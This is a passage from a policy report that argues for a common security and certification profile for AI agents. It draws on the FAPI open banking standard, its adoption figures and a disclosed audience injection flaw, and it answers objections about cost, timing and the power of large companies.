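Fett (2019), in *An Extensive Formal Security Analysis of the OpenID Financial-grade API*, modelled an early draft of the design mathematically before most companies depended on it, and found attacks, some severe, that broke its login and permission checks. The analysis then proved a corrected version secure within the model. FAPI 2.0 became final in February 2025, and the tests for the final version followed in July, according to the OpenID Foundation's *FAPI 2.0 Security Profile and FAPI 2.0 Message Signing* (2025). The agent profile in this section has not had a formal security analysis.

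In comments to the US consumer finance regulator, the OpenID Foundation (2025) gave these figures for October 2025:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Certified FAPI implementations worldwide | 3,500 |
| Active open banking users in Brazil | 55 million |
| Open banking users in the UK | 15 million |
| Open banking API calls a month in the UK | 2 billion |

These figures show that thousands of products can follow one profile. They do not measure how much fraud FAPI prevented, and they come from the organisation that maintains the standard. Governments led many of the schemes that use FAPI. In Brazil, certification was voluntary at first but later became a condition of taking part, The Paypers reports. A voluntary agent profile might spread much more slowly.

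Mandatory testing seems to have mattered. In a letter published in *OpenID Foundation Comments on CFPB Rule 1033 Regarding Open Banking* (Haine, 2024), the foundation says that schemes without mandatory testing had problems with interoperability and security, though it doesn't name the schemes. It recommends certifying live systems at least once a year.

Most of this certification is self-certification, in which a company runs the tests itself and publishes the result. Knowles (2026), in *OpenID Foundation unveils new independent testing plan*, reports that the foundation's service had supported more than 4,500 certified implementations across all its standards by March 2026. The OpenID Foundation's *Leading organisations join OIDF independent conformance test program* (2026) announced the first outside testers that month. For agents, self-certification is probably enough at the internal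 level, but a company that handles other people's money should have an outside tester run the tests.

The comparison has limits. FAPI covers how an app gets and uses permission, which corresponds roughly to requirements 1 and 2. It does not specify how banks should keep audit records across a chain of companies or when they should ask a person. Banks are also licensed and relatively easy to find, whereas anyone can run an agent.

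### Objections to a common profile

**It is too early for a shared standard.** Mistakes in a shared standard affect everyone who uses it, and correcting them can take years. In September 2024, researchers privately reported a flaw in OAuth, OpenID Connect, FAPI and CIBA, which Hosseyni, Kuesters and Würtele (2025) call an audience injection attack. A dishonest authorisation server could get an app to sign a login proof addressed to an honest server, then use that proof itself at the honest server.

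Jones's *Progress Report on Handling an Actionable Security Vulnerability* (2026) reports that companies updated their systems before the public disclosure in February 2025, but updating the specifications had taken 20 months and was still unfinished in May 2026. The OpenID Foundation's *Notice of a Security Vulnerability* (2025) reports no known compromises.

Both sides can cite this case, because one flaw exposed many systems at once, but a known group of experts could also issue a warning and agree on one repair. If each vendor had used its own design, researchers would have had to find and report each flaw separately. For agents, the objection is strong against the nine requirements without an approved base standard and weak against the other four. It would be sensible to make those four binding first and publish the other nine as a draft for trials.

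**Companies could easily comply without anyone reading the records**, and nobody yet knows how often they would look at them. But much of the records' value does not depend on routine reading, because software compares the limits before a purchase and people need the records only when something goes wrong. The greater danger is a log that satisfies an inspector but that nobody can search. Searching for the planted order from a month earlier would expose that problem.

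**Small companies and open-source developers cannot afford it.** Datos Insights' *CFPB Final Rulemaking on Dodd-Frank Section 1033* reports that small and midsize firms in the US consider FAPI unattainable and struggle even with simpler forms of data sharing. The OpenID Foundation told the regulator that Australia's open banking scheme began with a single accreditation process so heavy that it discouraged small innovators. In Brazil, however, small co-operative banks meet the same technical requirements as the largest ones. The foundation offers its test software for free and charges a small fee to publish a self-certification.

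The internal level keeps the burden low for agents that do little harm. The requirements apply to whoever runs an agent, so a volunteer who only publishes the code has no records to keep. A small deployer that buys things for customers would still have to meet every cross-company MUST that applies to it, and would probably have to pay a hosting company for the log and the approval system.

Someone also has to pay for the checks on the receiving side. Banks in several countries had to provide open banking connections free of charge, and the foundation says this became harder to sustain as traffic grew. It suggests usage-based fees, with low-volume, low-risk access free or nearly free. A small hotel that has to verify thousands of agents' requests might reasonably want the same arrangement.

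**It will help the largest companies.** They can send more people to standards meetings and may shape the rules to match how their own products already work. The OpenID Foundation also warns that where private companies control accreditation, large incumbents can set terms that favour themselves. In the UK, the nine largest banks were well covered early on, but many smaller banks and their customers were not.

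Having no profile favours large companies too. If 10 agencies and 20 airlines negotiate every connection separately, they need up to 200 arrangements, whereas a common profile requires 30 implementations, one for each company. A large agency can pay for 20 separate integrations, but a new one may manage only two. A better way to protect small companies is to keep the profile's text and tests public, let any qualified laboratory certify products, and give no single vendor control over admission.

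The worst operators will ignore the profile, and even a legitimate company may prefer weak rules. The OpenID Foundation describes a bank in an unnamed G7 country that argued for a lower common security standard so that criminals would attack its competitors instead. Services can respond by refusing consequential requests from agents that don't conform, as Brazil does by making certification a condition of entry. This gives an honest but careless deployer a strong reason to comply, but it would not have kept out the agents that broke into Hugging Face.
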